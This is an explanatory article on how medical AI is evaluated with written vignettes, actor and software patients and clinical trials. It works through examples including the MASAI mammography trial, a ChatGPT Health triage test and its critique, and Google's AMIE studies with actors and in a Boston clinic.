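# Simulated and proof-of-concept evaluation of medical AI: when simulated users and simulated patients can stand in for clinical trials

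## What a clinical trial shows and what a simulation replaces

Simulated evaluation of medical AI tests a system on something other than patients in the course of their care. The substitute may be a written case, an actor, software that plays a patient, an artificial health record, or an expert who takes the place of the intended clinician. Most published tests are of this kind. In *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) counted 4,609 peer-reviewed studies between January 2022 and September 2025 of large language models (LLMs), the text-trained AI systems behind most current medical chatbots. Of these, 1,857 dealt with simulated scenarios and 1,704 with exam-style tasks. Only 1,048 used data from real patients, and 19 of those were prospective randomised trials.

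### What a trial measures

A randomised controlled trial randomly assigns people, or the clinicians who treat them, to care with or without the AI system. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything else, including things nobody recorded, so researchers can attribute a later difference in health to the system. That difference depends on the staff, the clinic's habits and the patients as well as the software, so it can be zero even when the software is very accurate.

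Investigators in MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists, as usual. They then counted interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds because the readers missed them or because they grew in the meantime. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference of about one woman in 4,800. The investigators concluded that AI-supported screening was non-inferior, which means no worse than the usual method by more than a margin they had set beforehand. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) describes the same two rates as a "12% reduction", which is a stronger claim than non-inferiority.

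Without a comparison group, the same data would be much weaker evidence of the AI's effect. Hospitals can track deaths and lengths of stay after they install a system, but a fall in deaths might come from a mild winter or a new ward manager. In *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) call this follow-up clinical impact monitoring. They value it as a warning system but say it cannot establish what the AI caused.

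MASAI also produced results well before its interval cancers had been counted. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports a 44% cut in radiologists' reading work, published in 2023, and a 29% rise in cancers detected. The number of cancers detected is a surrogate outcome, a measure researchers use in place of what happens to the patient. Finding more cancers helps only if some of them would otherwise have done harm. The number of interval cancers is closer to what a woman cares about, and the number of deaths from breast cancer is closer still, but deaths take many more years to count.

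Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, recall that in the 1990s reformers in medicine attacked the practices of basing treatment on the opinions of individual experts and running trials on surrogates, such as the concentration of a substance in the blood. They argue that developers of medical AI are repeating both practices by training and grading systems mostly on human judgements and intermediate tasks.

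### Why developers look for substitutes

Trials must be very large to detect differences in rare outcomes. As a rule of thumb, each group needs about 16 × p(1 − p) / d² people, where p is the average rate of the outcome and d is the difference the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting. Suppose 4 in 1,000 patients at ordinary clinics later die or enter hospital, and an AI system would cut that to 3. Then p is 0.0035, d is 0.001, and each group needs about 56,000 people. These rates are invented, but the resulting trial size is realistic. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, cite simulations showing that their Kenyan trial would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events.

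Trials are also slow. Fosset and colleagues write that a trial typically takes at least a year to run, and often several years from design to publication, so the model may be out of date by the time the results are published. They are discussing risk-prediction software, which changes more slowly than chatbots do. The mismatch is worse for LLMs, and *Beyond GPT-4* describes clinical research as taking years while the models change in months. Even MASAI, which tested a comparatively settled technology, enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its interval-cancer results in January 2026. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, notes that the trial tested one version of one product, Transpara 1.7.0.

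This argument is easy to take too far. A simulated result also holds only for the version tested, though someone can rerun the simulation on the next version in an afternoon. A trial of an old version still gives evidence about how staff and patients behave around such software, and that behaviour may change less than the software does. Fosset and colleagues themselves want trials that adapt as the system changes, and they would still use randomisation and related causal methods to test whether patients benefit.

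Developers also have reasons to simulate that would hold even if trials were quick. *The Development and Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Model* (Haider, Prabha and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot for people recovering from surgery on made-up questions, partly to avoid giving patients bad advice and partly to present emergencies at will, such as uncontrolled bleeding, which are rare and unpredictable in real use. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026), a study of software that plays patients for medical students, uses conversations with actors because privacy makes recordings of real patients hard to obtain.

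### The links between an illness and its outcome

Following one use of a medical chatbot from start to finish helps show what a simulation replaces. A man with a blood clot in his lung types that he is short of breath and that it is probably his asthma. He leaves out the long flight he took last week. The chatbot tells him to "seek care promptly," which he takes to mean some time this week, so he waits two days. A clinic then sees him and decides whether to order a scan, and he may or may not recover.

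The six links are the patient's condition, what the patient says, what the system answers, what the user understands and does, what care follows, and what happens to the patient. A trial in ordinary care includes all six, while the common substitutes for one include far fewer.

| Test | How it works | Real links | Replaced or missing links |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vignette | The system receives a written description of a case with an agreed correct answer | The system's answer | An author supplies the condition and the patient's words; nobody acts on the answer |
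| Actor patient | A person trained to play a patient from a script talks with the system; medical schools say "standardised patient" | The system's answer, and human speech in a live conversation | The script supplies the condition and the facts; the actor needs no care |
| LLM-simulated patient | A language model with instructions to play a patient converses with the system | The system's answer | A script supplies the condition, and a model produces the patient's words and any reaction to the advice |
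| Synthetic record | The system reads artificial health records | The system's answer | Software generates the condition, the entries, and any later treatment and outcome |
| Simulated-use test | People carry out realistic tasks with the product, but nobody receives treatment | The user's own words, the system's answer, and what the user understands | A scenario supplies the illness; users state or act out their decision; no care follows |
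| Expert rating | Specialists score the system's answers | The system's answer, and sometimes a real patient's condition and question | Expert opinion stands in for the user's response, the care and the outcome |

The system's answer is real in every row, and it is the link developers can most easily change. None of the rows includes real care or a real patient outcome.

Some of the "replaced" entries include a good deal of clinical work that is easy to overlook. A vignette usually reads like a doctor's summary because its writer has already picked out the relevant facts and put them in order. Ranji, in *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage*, points out that LLMs do well on this kind of curated input, and that much of what clinicians train to do is reach a diagnosis from incomplete and disorderly information.

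Software that plays a patient restores the back-and-forth, at a price. *Doctorina MedBench* (2026), a test built on such a simulator, lists among the things it cannot reproduce physical examination, non-verbal behaviour and real patients' uncertainty. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, add that simulated users, whether actors or LLMs, typically need a validation of their own. What to validate them against is an awkward matter. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* compares LLM patients with human actors, so a simulator that passed would resemble an actor, and how far actors resemble patients would remain to be shown. (The vocabulary doesn't help here: in medical education a "simulated patient" is often a human being, and the software is a "virtual patient".)

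An evaluation can also replace the clinician. A stand-in provider is an expert who uses or judges a system in place of the clinician or health worker who would use it in practice. Suppose a company builds a tool for nurses in village clinics but tests it with hospital specialists. The specialists will phrase better questions, and they will probably catch wrong answers that a nurse working alone would follow, so the test measures how the tool performs with specialists rather than with nurses.

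### How the losses multiply

Take an invented chatbot that is right 95% of the time when it has the full case. In practice users convey the needed facts 70% of the time, and they act on correct advice 60% of the time. The share of users who get all the way through is

0.70 × 0.95 × 0.60 ≈ 0.40.

A developer who published only the first test's result would report a score of 95%, although only about 40% of users would do the right thing because of the chatbot's advice. A perfect model would raise that share to 42%, while getting 80% of users to convey the facts to the current model would raise it to nearly 46%.

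Multiplying the rates assumes that each is conditional on the earlier steps. The 95% must be the accuracy among users who conveyed the facts, and the 60% must be the share who act on the advice among users who conveyed the facts and received correct advice. Researchers often measure these rates in separate studies with different people, so the product can be wrong. For example, people who describe their symptoms carefully may also be more likely to follow advice. If 75% of that group act on it, the total is 50%.

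The 40% leaves out users who act correctly because the chatbot guessed well from poor information, or because they ignored it and went to the hospital anyway. If half of the remaining 60% do so, about 70% of users act correctly overall. But perhaps 70% of people would have acted correctly without a chatbot. The chatbot would then have no benefit, and detecting that would require a trial comparing people with and without it, because the three rates don't include that comparison.

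Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, did a similar accounting with real data from an Oxford study of 1,298 people, in which chatbots identified relevant conditions 95% of the time alone and 34% of the time with users. They treat the gap between test and use as a sum of contributions, one for each assumption that fails. They attribute about 31 of the 61 percentage points to how patients write and converse, and the remaining 30 to what people did with the answers. Better tests can address the first portion, since researchers can collect real conversations and build them in. They argue that measuring the second requires observing human decisions. The split is rough because each share depends on the order of the steps in the calculation, as they acknowledge, and because the 30 points are a remainder that could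 contain anything the earlier steps missed.

### Four claims a study can make

Reports on medical AI tend to run together four claims that need different evidence.

**The system can do the task.** Given suitable input, it produces the right answer. Tests with vignettes or LLM-simulated patients can support this claim because it concerns only the system's answer. A proof-of-concept study is an early study that shows a system can do a task under favourable conditions. It does not estimate the system's effect in care.

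**People can use it.** The intended users, with their own vocabulary and level of attention, get the right answer from it and understand what to do. Evidence for this has to include those users or a substitute already shown to predict their behaviour.

**The system is safe enough to try.** This means judging that some patients can be exposed to it under supervision. The judgement depends on how often the system fails, how bad the failures are, and whether somebody would catch them in time. It is a much weaker claim than that the system is safe, which may be hard to show even in a large trial when the harms are rare.

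**It improves health.** Patients do better with the system than they would have done without it, and that takes a comparison.

Evidence that a system can do a task does not establish that patients can use it, as a test of a surgical chatbot by Haider and colleagues shows. The researchers wrote 250 questions, reworded them to make 750, and had three physicians score the answers without patients taking part. The chatbot handled 246 of the 250 core questions correctly (98.4%), which is strong evidence that it can do the task. But its answers averaged an 11th-grade reading level, which the researchers want to lower to between 6th and 8th grade before large-scale use. They also say that performance with real patients remains untested.

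But their conclusion that the system is ready for clinical trials is a claim about safety, and the main evidence for it is that the system flagged all 30 emergencies. A perfect score on 30 independent cases is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 10%. These 30 cases were variations on only ten situations, and if the variants of each situation tend to succeed or fail together, the limit is nearer 26%. That risk might be acceptable in a trial where a nurse reads every exchange as it happens, but not for a patient bleeding at home at night with only the chatbot to consult.

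## Written cases and the form in which the answer is asked for

Vignette tests are quick to run and put no patient at risk, but their scores can depend heavily on details such as how many different illnesses the cases cover and whether the system may answer in sentences. News reports tend to leave these details out.

### How researchers build the test

Clinicians write most of the cases. The best-known set is the 45 vignettes that Semigran and colleagues drew up in 2015 from textbooks and similar material. One describes, in a doctor's words, a 67-year-old woman who "presents with 3 days of worsening dyspnea." Language models now write some cases too. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) used a model to write its cases and instructed it to include in each message every clinical fact needed to choose the right level of urgency. That makes the answers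 fair to grade, but it also excludes patients who forget to mention something important.

Systems that ask questions are harder to test with vignettes, which aren't written to answer their questions. In *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, two physicians therefore added details they expected the apps to ask for, such as when the complaint began and how bad the pain was.

Two or three physicians usually set the correct answer by rating each case independently and then settling their disagreements. Researchers often report how well the physicians' initial ratings matched as kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Physicians who agree closely can still be wrong, since they may share an assumption that other doctors would dispute.

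Scoring is easy if the system has to pick a letter. If it answers in sentences, a person or another model must decide which urgency level the advice matches, and advice like "get seen today, but go to the emergency department now if your sugar is high" may not fit any level on the scale.

### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health feature, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing its triage two days later for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They note that good marks in licensing exams do not ensure safe advice.

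The researchers wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions each. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood results and vital signs. They made 16 variants of each of these 60 versions by varying the patient's race and sex, whether a friend made a misleading remark about the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as poor insurance. They sent each of the resulting 960 messages in a new conversation.

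Three physicians assigned each vignette to one of four levels: monitor at home (A), see a doctor within weeks (B), see a doctor within 24–48 hours (C), or go to the emergency department now (D). The kappa for their agreement was 0.90. All three belonged to the research team, and one had compiled the guidelines they used, so outside doctors might agree with them less. Half the vignettes had a single correct level, and for the other half the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

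The messages differed considerably from what a worried person would type. They listed symptoms and history under headings, with instructions for the chatbot to use only the information given and to reply with an explanation of at most 150 words, one letter and a confidence percentage. The last line was an instruction to choose a letter even if the chatbot would normally ask questions first.

On the vignettes with a single correct level, ChatGPT Health chose correctly in 35% of responses at level A, 93% at level B, 77% at level C and 48% at level D. The errors at level A were mostly advice to book an appointment, and none sent the patient to the emergency department. At level D, 33 of 64 responses (52%) under-triaged the case, all by advising a visit within 24–48 hours. Where the physicians had accepted two levels, 96% of responses matched one of them, though a friend's remark raised the share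 of recommendations that changed from 3% to 13%. Race and sex had no significant effect, but the data were too sparse to rule out a meaningful one.

The researchers also tested whether the product displayed its suicide crisis line banner in seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, again in two versions. The banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 vignettes. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking pills, it appeared in all 16 variants of the symptoms-only version and in none of the variants that included normal blood results. The researchers describe the banner as inverted relative to risk. Seven scenarios give limited support for that pattern, but they are enough to show that the banner was unreliable.

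### How many emergencies lie behind the 52%

Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the press release from the researchers' institution, states that the tool under-triaged "more than half of cases that physicians determined required emergency care." The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* shows that there were four emergency vignettes covering two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood). Someone who read only the press release would probably imagine dozens of emergencies.

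| Emergency | Version | Under-triaged responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asthma attack | With test results | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma attack | Symptoms and history only | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | With test results | 5 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Symptoms and history only | 0 of 16 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. In the published *Peer Review File*, one of the journal's reviewers first questioned the four vignettes and later pointed out that they covered only two conditions. The reviewer added that "the model isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if the variations hardly affect its answers.

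Statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. Here m is the number of responses per case, and ρ is the correlation between responses to the same case, which is 1 if every variant of a case gets the same result. With 16 responses per case and a correlation of 0.5,

1 + 15 × 0.5 = 8.5, and 64 / 8.5 ≈ 7.5.

So the 64 responses carry about as much information as 7.5 independent ones. The 0.5 is an assumption, but an analysis-of-variance estimate from the four counts in the table comes out higher, at about 0.62, which leaves only about 6. With 64 independent responses, the margin of error around 52% would be roughly 12 percentage points. With 7.5 it is roughly 36, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 87%. Even this range assumes that someone drew the four vignettes at random from all emergencies, and nobody did. (Ramaswamy and colleagues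 did allow for clustering in their hypothesis tests.)

In response to the reviewer, the researchers tested four more emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Pooling the six illnesses gives 33 errors in 192 responses, or 17%, but that figure is no more reliable than the 52%, because the researchers chose the extra cases for their classic presentations and ran them on 27 January, possibly on a different version of the model.

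A narrower finding is better supported. In January 2026, ChatGPT Health, given this prompt, usually told a person with worsening asthma to see a doctor in the next day or two. It sometimes gave the same advice to a person whose blood results met the criteria for ketoacidosis.

### Letters and sentences

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test's design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios," because health conversations do not usually unfold that way. The journal's reviewer had similarly suggested that the chatbot might hedge more if it could answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied during the review that a fixed format makes scoring reproducible, and that OpenAI's own HealthBench also relies on situations that physicians made up. They confirmed that they had tried no other wording and listed the requirement to answer with a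 letter among the study's limitations.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) compared answer formats in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. In their first experiment, they gave each of five models an asthma case 50 times. The model had to choose a lettered answer in 25 runs and could answer in free text in the other 25. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of the 25 forced-choice runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. All three recommended it in every free-text run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered correctly in every run in both formats.

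This result is striking, but it comes from one case, which a language model wrote under a physician's direction and which was not part of the original test. So the group ran a second experiment with the 60 original vignettes, leaving out the variations in race, sex and so on. They tested six models in four formats. For two of the formats, a model rewrote the vignettes in a patient's voice, and a physician checked that the rewrites kept the facts and the urgency. Two language models judged the free-text answers.

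| Message | Form of answer | Accepted level, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original prompt | Letter, explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording without the answer rules | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style rewrite | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style rewrite | One letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time free text did worse. The group had argued in an earlier version of the paper that natural conversation restores accurate triage, but now says this does not hold in general. The two experiments also gave different results for asthma. In free text, three models sent the first experiment's patient to the emergency department every time, while none of the six did so for the original symptoms-only patient. The models differed somewhat between the experiments, but the more likely explanation is that one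 description was more alarming than the other.

Every supposed miss behind the 50% figure was scored as C. In the symptoms-only ketoacidosis case, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, to be seen today, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The scale has no level between "within 24–48 hours" and "now," and the judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions. When the models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose D in all 12 runs.

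Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected a new response for each format, so the advice itself may have changed along with the scoring. They do not claim that the models gave the same good advice throughout. For someone with ketoacidosis, "be seen today" could be worse advice than "go now." How much worse depends on what people do when they read a conditional plan, which a vignette cannot measure.

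The critique also doesn't establish how ChatGPT Health behaves, because the group never tested it. The product was not available in their region, so they queried the underlying kinds of model directly, without the product's configuration. Their experiments therefore don't test the crisis banner either. They compare their 16.7% with the product's record on the same four unvaried vignettes, where it under-triaged one of four. This comparison overstates the product's performance, because ChatGPT Health gave the right letter for the symptoms-only asthma case in the unvaried form but the wrong one in all 15 other variants.

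The asthma finding largely held when the models were changed. With the original prompt, the six models sent the symptoms-only patient to the emergency department in 4 of 12 runs, and no other format did better. Whether D was the right answer is still disputed. Ramaswamy and colleagues point to raised carbon dioxide, low oxygen and a reduced peak flow as signs of impending respiratory failure. Those values support D for the version that includes them, but the symptoms-only version omits them and is still labeled D. The critics' physician did not think D was the only defensible choice for a patient who could still speak in full sentences.

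Ramaswamy and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. In a follow-up on small open models, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), multiple choice helped some models and hurt another, which suggests that vignette scores can't simply be corrected for format.

Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* that by June OpenAI was using a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, for free users. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test on respiratory questions, found that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk responses (8%), compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. The drop from 52% to 8% does not measure progress because the cases were different.

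### Whether written cases predict practice

Health researchers used vignettes to assess doctors long before medical chatbots existed. Peabody and colleagues compared vignettes and chart review with visits by actor patients, which they treated as the gold standard. According to the summary in *Vignette Research Methodology*, vignettes came closer to the actor patients' results than chart review did. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Quality of Care in 6 Countries of Eastern Europe* likewise describes vignettes as correlating well with what physicians do and as cheap enough to use across whole countries.

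Chart review is a fairly weak standard to beat, because doctors don't write down everything they do. The comparison also took place in an outpatient clinic. *Assessing Complex Emergency Management with Clinical Case-Vignettes* notes that earlier validation had not covered complex emergencies. This gap matters because emergency cases get so much attention in chatbot tests.

Other research has found a "know-do gap," a difference between what clinicians say they would do for a described patient and what they do when one walks in. For *The Agreement Between Virtual Patient and Unannounced Standardized Patient Assessments*, researchers sent actors unannounced to primary-care clinics in seven Chinese provinces, and at least a week later tested the same clinicians on the same conditions using software cases. They could match 146 pairs of scores from 720 visits. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement,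 agreement between the two methods was 0.37 for history-taking, 0.27 for physical examination and −0.03 for ordering tests. A clinician's score on the software was therefore a poor predictor of what that clinician did with an actor. This is compatible with Peabody's result if vignettes measure the average level of care fairly accurately but rank individual clinicians badly.

Part of the gap may arise because written cases supply information that clinicians would otherwise have to gather themselves. In *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases*, providers in rural China who saw actors with symptoms of diabetes completed only 17% of the recommended questions and examinations. A vignette that supplies the history and the blood results would hide most of those omissions.

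Clinicians may skip questions when the waiting room is full, which doesn't happen with chatbots, so the size of the clinicians' gap can't be applied to them. But a similar gap appeared in the asthma experiment, where three models recommended emergency care in their own words and then chose a less urgent option when they had to answer with a letter.

### Patients' own words

Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024), in *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, tested whether clinician-written cases give a misleading picture of apps meant for the public. They collected 45 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice, choosing them to match the mix of symptoms that people enter into symptom checkers. They corrected typing errors and units but changed little else. Two physicians rated the urgency of each post, and the researchers compared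 results on these posts with those on the 45 Semigran vignettes.

The average accuracy of symptom checkers was 49% on the Semigran cases and 68% on the posts. For five LLMs from 2023 it was 58% and 68%, and for laypeople it hardly differed. The rankings also changed between the two sets. The symptom checker from Drugs.com fell from first place to seventh, and NHS 111 rose from eighth to joint first. Someone choosing an app for a health service would have chosen differently depending on the test set.

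For the LLMs, however, the improvement seems to come from the mix of cases rather than the patients' wording. The published percentages imply that the Semigran set had 15 cases at each of three levels of urgency, while the posts included 30 non-emergencies, 13 self-care cases and 2 emergencies. LLMs were good at non-emergencies in both sets. If they had been as accurate at each level of urgency in the posts as they were in the Semigran set, they would have scored 67.0% on the posts, and they actually scored 67.6%. The same calculation gives only 52% for the symptom checkers, so most of their gain must have another cause.

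Two emergencies are also far too few to show whether LLMs recognise an emergency in a patient's own words. People rarely post on Reddit during an emergency such as a stroke, so researchers need other sources for serious cases. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* based its vignettes on real patients whose incorrect triage had led to reports to the authorities. The symptom checker was accurate on 91% of these vignettes.

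*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2%, though definitions varied between studies. In one of those studies, 53% of patients the tool had classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. A vignette test would still have counted each correct classification of these patients as a success.

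### What a failure and a success are worth

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their test was conservative, because if ChatGPT Health misses emergencies when the information is clean and complete, it is unlikely to do better with what real people type. The Oxford study, in which chatbots did far worse with users than alone, gives this some support. But the test gave patients no chance to reply, as they could in a real conversation. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' free-text runs, 37% of answers included a direct question to the patient, and 60% made the advice depend on information the model had not been given. A patient who replied with a glucose reading might have got better advice on the next turn. The error rate in use could therefore be higher or lower than in the test.

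A vignette failure is therefore good evidence that a system can go wrong on a certain kind of input, but it isn't a reliable way to estimate how often that will happen. Developers have reason to look for the fault, and testers have reason to repeat the case with other wordings and answer formats before anyone relies on the system. If the failure persists across formats and doctors outside the team agree on the right answer, there is a much stronger reason to hold back the product.

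Success on written cases is weaker evidence than it seems. ChatGPT Health had a perfect score on 128 textbook responses, but these covered only four illnesses, so the result has the same weakness as the surgical chatbot's perfect score on 30 emergencies. The true miss rate would be below about 2.3% if all 128 responses were independent, but it could be as high as 53% if each illness counts as a single case. Kopka and colleagues also point out that models may have seen old published vignettes and their solutions in training.

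More cases, and newer ones, would help with those problems, but the tests would still lack a conversation. Fraile Navarro and colleagues want tests in which the model can ask questions and receive answers that the researchers wrote beforehand, so that every model faces the same patient. *CARE-Bench* (2026) partly does this by releasing the patient's information in stages and checking whether the advice changes when it should.

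## Actors as patients, and the same system in a clinic

Unlike a written case, an actor playing a patient can answer follow-up questions. Medical schools examine students with actor patients, and developers of medical chatbots have adopted the method. One such chatbot, Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), takes a patient's history and suggests diagnoses. Researchers tested it first with actors and later with patients at a clinic in Boston.

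### How the examination works

*Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) describes the objective structured clinical examination, in which a student moves through a series of stations, often 8 to 12. At each station, an actor plays a patient from a script, and the student has a fixed time to take a history, reach a diagnosis or do some other task. A trained examiner watches and marks the performance against a checklist.

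The script makes the examination fair because every student meets the same patient, so a difference in marks should come from the students. But training an actor to be consistent removes things that make real consultations hard. The actor isn't in pain or frightened, remembers when the symptoms began, and gives the scripted answer when asked the right question. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) calls actor patients a gold standard for assessing trainees but says they are not representative of clinical care. Scripted cases also have definite answers, which many real complaints never get.

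Scriptwriters can restore some of the difficulty. In many of the 100 cases that Liévin and colleagues used, the patient withheld or misstated information, or had several diseases at once. But the writer still decides what the patient hides, so the test covers only the kinds of confusion the writer thought of.

### The original AMIE study

The first comparison is now mostly of historical interest because it used a version of AMIE built on PaLM 2, which Google has long since replaced. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared that version with 20 primary care physicians in Canada and India on 159 scripted cases. An actor played each case twice by live text chat, once with AMIE and once with a physician, in random order. Each chat lasted at most 20 minutes. The actors didn't know which they were talking to, and both AMIE and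 the physicians had instructions not to disclose whether they were human.

After each chat, AMIE or the physician produced a ranked list of three to ten possible diagnoses and a plan for tests and treatment. Three specialists, given the script and its correct diagnosis, then rated the conversation, the list and the plan without knowing whether they came from AMIE or the physician.

AMIE's lists included the correct diagnosis significantly more often, whether the researchers counted only the first entry or all ten. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and actors did so on 25 of 26. The researchers also gave AMIE the physicians' conversations to diagnose from, and it did about as well as it had from its own. This suggests that AMIE was no better than the physicians at asking questions but was better at interpreting the answers. (An automated rater scored this last comparison.)

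Several features of the design favoured AMIE. Physicians rarely hold consultations by live text chat, and those in the study had only two practice sessions. AMIE's replies were longer and more structured, which may have made them seem more caring. Most of the work in primary care is ruling disease out, but only about 13 of the 159 cases involved a patient without a new disease of concern, so the test would barely penalise a system that flags disease too readily.

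The actors were medical students, residents and nurse practitioners, so they knew medical vocabulary much better than most patients do. Tu and colleagues found a sign that this could matter when they ran AMIE with software patients, which they had also used to train it. Its diagnoses were less accurate when the patient had low English literacy.

Later actor studies made the task harder. In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), 19 physicians and a version of AMIE that could interpret images and documents worked through 105 cases. In another study, Liévin and colleagues spread each case over three visits. Specialists judged AMIE's overall plan appropriate in 95% of cases after the first visit, compared with 72% for physicians.

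### The clinic in Boston

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between April and November 2025. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study. Patients with an urgent-care appointment chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked about the complaint and then offered possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss at the visit.

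A physician watched every chat by video call and screen sharing, and was instructed to stop it if the patient was in danger or distress or asked to stop, or if AMIE's advice might cause harm. The physician then talked with the patient and corrected any mistakes. The clinic's own provider, a physician or nurse practitioner, was supposed to read the transcript and a summary before the visit. Eight weeks later, three internists reviewed each patient's record and decided on a final diagnosis.

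The practice scheduled 1,452 urgent-care visits during the study, and 140 eligible patients agreed by phone to take part. Of these, 114 started a chat. Technical problems or departures from the protocol ended seven of those sessions, system failures ended five, and two patients turned out to have a pregnancy-related or mental health concern, which the study excluded. That left 100 completed conversations. Two of those patients then missed their appointments, so the analysis covers 98.

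AMIE's list included the final diagnosis, or something very close to it, for 88 of the 98 patients (90%). The diagnosis was among the first three entries for 73 patients (75%) and first for 55 (56%). Physicians who rated AMIE's and the providers' work blind found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of the plans. They rated the providers' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

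The 90% may overstate AMIE's accuracy somewhat. For 52 patients, the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement without a confirming test, and the provider may have read AMIE's list first. The internists who reviewed the records hadn't seen AMIE's output, but the providers who wrote the records often had. In 57% of 44 survey responses, providers who had been able to read AMIE's material said it had definitely or probably changed what they did. AMIE did tend to be more accurate for patients without a confirming test, but this could also be because their illnesses were simpler.

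### What changed between the two studies

Almost everything changed between the test with actors and the one in the clinic, including the underlying model, although the system was still called AMIE.

| | Original actor study | Clinic study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | PaLM 2 with extra medical training | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 conversations, without extra medical training |
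| Patients | Actors with clinical backgrounds | Adults with one non-emergency complaint |
| Left out | Children, psychiatry, intensive care and hospital inpatients | Emergencies, known pregnancy, mental health complaints, people whose primary language was not English, and people who had only a phone |
| AMIE's information | The chat | The chat |
| Clinicians' information | The chat | A consultation, the medical record, any physical examination and, if they read it, AMIE's transcript |
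| Clinicians' usual way of working | No: live text chat | Yes: in person or by telehealth |
| Correct diagnosis | Part of the script | Review of the record after eight weeks |
| Comparison | AMIE and a physician each took the same case, in random order | Every patient met AMIE first and then a provider; no group went without AMIE |

AMIE clearly outperformed physicians in the actor study, but not in the clinic. The actor study may have been a poor guide, or clinicians may do much better when they can examine patients, read their records and talk to them normally. In many cases, the clinicians also had AMIE's notes. The clinic study can't separate these explanations. It also can't establish how often clinicians used the notes, because they returned surveys for only 60 of the 98 visits, and in 16 of those they reported having had no chance to read the notes.

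To keep the ratings blind, the researchers cut both lists to the length of the shorter one, because AMIE's were usually longer. This also removed any advantage AMIE gained from listing more possibilities. The blinding was only partly successful, since raters guessed which output was AMIE's in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, or about 70% of the time they guessed.

AMIE's weakness on cost and practicality is easier to understand. An actor does not have to pay for a scan or take a day off work to have one. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that because AMIE lacked the patient's record and a physical examination, it reasonably considered more diagnoses and therefore proposed more tests. If so, giving it the record might help, but that would need testing.

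Conversation quality carried over best to the clinic, at least in physicians' opinion. On every criterion, they rated most of AMIE's conversations favourable or very favourable, and Brodeur and colleagues take this as a sign that results with actors translate to real settings. The newer model may partly explain the ratings.

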